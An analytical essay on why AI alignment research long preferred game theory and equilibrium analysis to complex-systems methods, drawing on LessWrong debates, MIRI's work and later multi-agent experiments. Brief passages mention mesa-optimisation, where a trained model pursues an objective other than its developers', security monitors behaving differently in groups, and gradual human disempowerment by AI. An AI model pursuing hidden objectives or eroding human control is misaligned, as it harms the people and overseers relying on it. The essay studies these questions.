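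This is first-hand testimony, so the silence is well documented. But that silence should have hindered game theory at least as much as complex-systems research, because game theory starts from conflicting interests.

Critch's suggestion that the community's dislike of politics also played a part is more speculative. He points to the popularity of Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which at least 32 well-rated LessWrong posts cite. Christiano replied that people were avoiding attempts to shift the balance of power, but that alignment researchers did a lot of work on how conflicts arise. If he is right, the dislike of politics did little to discourage research on bargaining between AIs.

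There is clearer evidence that alignment researchers tended to start with the simplest case. An early MIRI agenda set out the problem of aligning one AI with one person. Critch, who trained as a mathematician, considers starting with a simple case the normal way to approach something confusing. He speculates that MIRI's supporters later defended the simple version too firmly because prominent AI researchers were dismissing the whole subject.

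One reader thought this habit was nearly enough to explain the neglect, and drew a comparison with the Prisoners' Dilemma, which has a larger literature than the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters do best if they all pursue the same stag. The comparison is shaky, since a Stag Hunt can also have just two players. The habit might still explain why game theory came next. After one agent, the simplest case is two agents with a table of payoffs, and a changing population of thousands is much more complex. This explanation is conjecture, since nobody in these exchanges reports having chosen game theory for that reason.

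There is better evidence that the preference for equilibrium analysis came from decision theory. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of how an ideal agent should choose, but had trouble with cases where the agent's surroundings contained another such agent. To predict the second agent, the first has to predict what the second will predict about the first, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a solution called a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such agents will do, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Agents that consult it and then choose their best action play a Nash equilibrium against each other.

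Researchers who began with a theory of one rational agent thus arrived at equilibrium by extending that theory. Critch doubts that reflective oracles influenced the wider community much, but he mentions Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which brought the vocabulary of equilibrium to a general audience.

A related explanation is that researchers expected advanced AI to be close to ideally rational. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that game theory might describe advanced agents better than it describes people, but it is a guess that this idea motivated the whole field. Someone who believed it would have had a good reason to ignore the quirks of existing systems, because they would have expected further progress to remove them. The road experiment fits that view poorly, because the newer GPT-6 Luna locked onto one road even without the warning that the older model needed.

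The cost of simulation is the explanation with the least evidence. Running 1,000 language-model agents is expensive even now, but for most of the period there were no such agents to run. *What complexity science and simulation have to offer* was written by a professional simulation builder who wanted effective altruists to use simulations, yet it expresses uncertainty about whether anyone understood the relevant AI scenarios well enough to simulate them usefully. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about older agent-based models, whose agents followed a few hand-written rules because nothing better was available. The lack of realistic agents probably discouraged more people than the price of computing.

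### The reputation of complexity science

Many alignment researchers had also learned to distrust the word "emergence", which is central to complex-systems research. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared emergence with phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things released. He objected that the usual definition covers everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent does not explain it.

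The argument is sound against people who offer "emergence" as an explanation, but it does not apply to a model that derives a crash from stated rules. *Emergence spirals: what Yudkowsky gets wrong*, a post written about 18 years later by a self-described non-expert, tries to defend the concept by proposing ways to measure it.

The physics-trained critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that complexity science has no real subject, and linked to Yudkowsky's essay, long after it was published, as a good summary of the word's emptiness. The critic also made a more technical complaint about power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Physicists find power laws in materials at a critical point, such as the exact temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Complexity researchers have found apparent power laws in the sizes of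 cities and the biology of animals, and some have inferred that these are critical systems too.

The critic replied that critical points in physics nearly always require fine-tuning, and that many supposed power laws are hard to distinguish from other distributions, such as the log-normal. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, and a log-normal curve can be nearly straight over the range of the data. Another commenter, who otherwise defended the field, agreed that too many people claim a power law just because the graph looks straight.

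Complexity science caused some of the damage itself. Petter Holme, an insider with some affection for the field, remarks in *What complexity science is, and why* (2021) that its books and articles spend a lot of effort defining it, often with a disclaimer that the definition is incomplete or conflicts with others.

### Habryka and Ammann

The most detailed record of these doubts is *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Habryka and Ammann, 2023), a conversation published on LessWrong in December 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Nora Ammann discuss whether complex systems research deserves alignment researchers' attention. Ammann was involved in PIBBSS, a programme that looks for principles of intelligent behaviour shared by living things, societies and machines.

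Habryka began with a strong expectation that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". He had worked through papers associated with the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known centre, several times and concluded that they lacked real substance. More broadly, he thought that much interdisciplinary work lacked a shared way of settling disagreements, such as a proof or a statistical test, which helps researchers make steady progress.

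He also suspected that such work overvalues a mixture of backgrounds relative to general ability. In support, he said that it is not that rare for a researcher to win Nobel prizes in two fields, but only Marie Curie has won them in two sciences.

Ammann agreed that some of the work lacked substance and declined to defend the field as a whole. But she thought its better researchers shared a method, because they define their subject by its tools, such as network science, dynamical systems and control theory, rather than by what they study. She also credited them with paying attention to environments. A researcher who holds the environment fixed to study what happens inside a system may later forget doing so and conclude that everything important was inside. Magistrali and Shani's security monitors, which behaved differently in groups than alone, are a later example of what she meant.

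Habryka liked the idea of defining a field by its methods, but asked "Where are the wins?" Ammann's clearest example was complexity economics, which relaxes the usual economic assumptions. Habryka wanted to know whether this had worked. He read a good deal about economics but rarely came across the approach.

As a small test, they then looked at a claim Habryka found on Wikipedia that the economic complexity index, which rates countries by the variety and sophistication of their exports, predicts growth 5 to 20 times better than standard measures of governance, competitiveness and education. Habryka guessed that the comparison was rigged and that past growth would predict future growth even better. A quick search turned up no such refutation and a favourable article from Our World in Data, so he conceded that the index probably captured something real. Neither of them checked the comparison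 with past growth, and a good forecast of national income would be only indirect evidence about AI agents.

Ammann also conceded that the approach had fewer visible successes than she would have predicted, which lowered her opinion of it somewhat. She suggested that successful ideas may stop looking unorthodox once mainstream researchers adopt them. This is plausible, but it would make the approach hard to judge, because the ideas still seen as unorthodox would mostly be the ones that failed.

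Much of the remaining conversation was about theories that change what they describe. Ammann gave the example of a World Bank forecast that affects investment in the country it covers. Habryka expected such effects to be small in most of economics, where supply will meet demand whether or not people have heard of the theory. He also worried that researchers who dwell on their own influence turn into advocates.

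For AI agents the effect can be large, as when the warning that many drivers would switch roads stopped them from switching.

Habryka said he found MIRI's work on transparent game theory, in which agents can inspect each other's reasoning, more relevant to such problems than most complexity science. His question about wins was reasonable, but he did not apply it equally to MIRI's work, much of which was still theoretical in 2025.

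Ammann also listed research she hoped would produce results, including work on how prompts evolve among interacting language models and on "messy" risks that no single AI causes. Some of it has since done so, such as Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment on selection among prompts, which would be a better answer to Habryka's question today than the export index.

### A difference in taste

A commenter on the dialogue thought the two participants had spent too long on self-reference, which the commenter did not consider the field's core idea. To this commenter, good complexity science applies the physicist's way of thinking to things physicists do not usually study. Another reader objected that self-reference is central for David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, who defines the field as the study of matter that forms theories about its world. Krakauer's definition excludes hurricanes,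 which Herbert Simon's definition counts as complex systems. Such basic disagreement among the field's sympathisers supports Habryka's complaint.

The first commenter also said that many physicists and mathematicians dislike messy, practical or data-driven problems. Albert-László Barabási became famous by studying the structure of real networks such as the internet. The commenter thought graph theorists could have made the same discoveries ten years earlier, but the internet is only one graph and is unlikely to yield neat theorems. People in complex systems, by contrast, expect to find good mathematics by looking closely at something that matters. The commenter wanted more of this approach in AI safety, where work often lacks either the depth of physics or complexity science's contact with reality.

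This is the best statement of the idea that alignment researchers prefer theorems. It is still an insider's impression, though Habryka's emphasis on proof and statistical testing is consistent with it. The preference is also defensible, because proofs are easier to check than simulations. It would become a bias if researchers chose problems because they could prove something about them.

### The dissenters

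The 2022 post series Pragmatic AI Safety had similarly criticised much safety research for betting that advanced AI is best represented as a mathematical object. It argued that trained models, the companies that build them and the research community are all complex systems, whose failures people usually discover through experience rather than careful thought. It therefore put a high value on broad influences such as a company's safety culture.

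The series also advised spreading effort across many problems. Suppose a good outcome requires a technical solution, a company willing to use it, and rules that stop others from ignoring it. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of getting all three is 12.5%. Adding 45 percentage points to one factor's chance raises the combined chance to about 24%, while adding 15 points to each raises it to about 27%. The advantage of spreading effort is modest, and it would disappear if one factor were much easier to improve than the others.

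As a cautionary example, the series said that safety researchers had concentrated on reinforcement learning while most progress was coming from other kinds of deep learning. Reinforcement learning has since become central again to how developers train AI agents, which supports the general advice more than the example.

The series' claim that complex-systems theory is predictive is weaker. One of its lessons comes from *The Systems Bible*, first published in 1975, which observed that the parts of an organisation tend to put their own goals first. The series treated this as an early prediction of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model develops an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. The resemblance is interesting, but nobody could have used the book to forecast which models would do this.

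One reader objected that scientists already analyse nonlinear systems by breaking them into parts, as epidemiologists do with equations for infection and recovery. Another argued that engineers developed systems theory by learning from accidents, whereas the worst AI failure might leave no chance to learn. The same reader asked how a company could afford a better safety culture if its competitors spent the money on more capable AI. Game theorists study this kind of question, and the series needed to answer it because a company is unlikely to keep following advice that puts it at a disadvantage unless incentives change.

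Most of the series is about running a research field and making organisations safer. It is much less useful for forecasting what fifty interacting agents will do.

The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague comes closer to that problem. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, previously studied phase transitions and networks as a physicist. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed him about a December 2023 paper that compares language models with the agents of active inference, a theory from neuroscience. The theory describes an organism as constantly trying to reduce its prediction errors, a different starting point from an agent that maximises a payoff.

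In an answer collected in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit directed a reader to his group and to PIBBSS, and said LessWrong had little such work because it was "an unfavorable environment for this line of thinking". LessWrong did publish Ammann's dialogue and the posts on pragmatic safety, but its readers' scepticism may still have affected what people chose to work on. Kulveit's group advertised for staff in October 2025, and he described it as small enough for everyone to know what the others were doing.

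A 2026 LessWrong post on modelling society argued that equilibrium models work in ordinary conditions but can fail in a bank run or a flash crash. It also argued that agent-based models often produce what their modellers put into them. If a modeller rewards agents for cooperating and they cooperate, the model has not shown that cooperation emerges.

The main concern in the post was that both kinds of model fix in advance what counts as an agent. A company might come to consist of a few people and many AIs, or copies of one model might act together across several companies. The analyst would then have the wrong list of players, and simulating them in more detail would not help. The post proposes treating agents as processes that can merge, split and redraw their boundaries. It describes this as a programme for later work, so there are no forecasts yet to judge it by.

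### Has the preference weakened?

Complex-systems ideas have become more prominent since the start of 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy draws on them, as does Barfuss and colleagues' proposal to combine fields. In January 2025 Kulveit, Ammann, Krueger and others published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power.

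Experiments on groups of language models have also multiplied. Some come from outside alignment research, so they are weak evidence of alignment researchers' preferences. Game theorists continued to work on safe Pareto improvements through 2025 and 2026. Researchers seem to have added the newer methods without abandoning the older ones. Counting grants and papers by method would test this better than listing examples.

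The change most likely happened because researchers can now buy access to capable agents and have fifty of them choose between two roads, which nobody could do when MIRI wrote its first agendas. Ammann's arguments were available earlier and did not bring it about.

Until about 2023, relying mainly on equilibrium analysis was reasonable. A theorem about ideal agents holds for any agent that meets its assumptions, while a simulation of imaginary AIs would have depended on made-up rules. Neglecting complex-systems methods almost completely was harder to justify. Sato and colleagues had found chaos in a two-player game in 2002, and the flash crash came in 2010. Both can be described without the word "emergence". The field could have spared a few researchers to study learning dynamics, and they could have had forecasting methods ready when developers began to deploy agents in groups. Relying mainly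 on equilibrium analysis is also harder to defend now that researchers can check forecasts against the same models that companies use.
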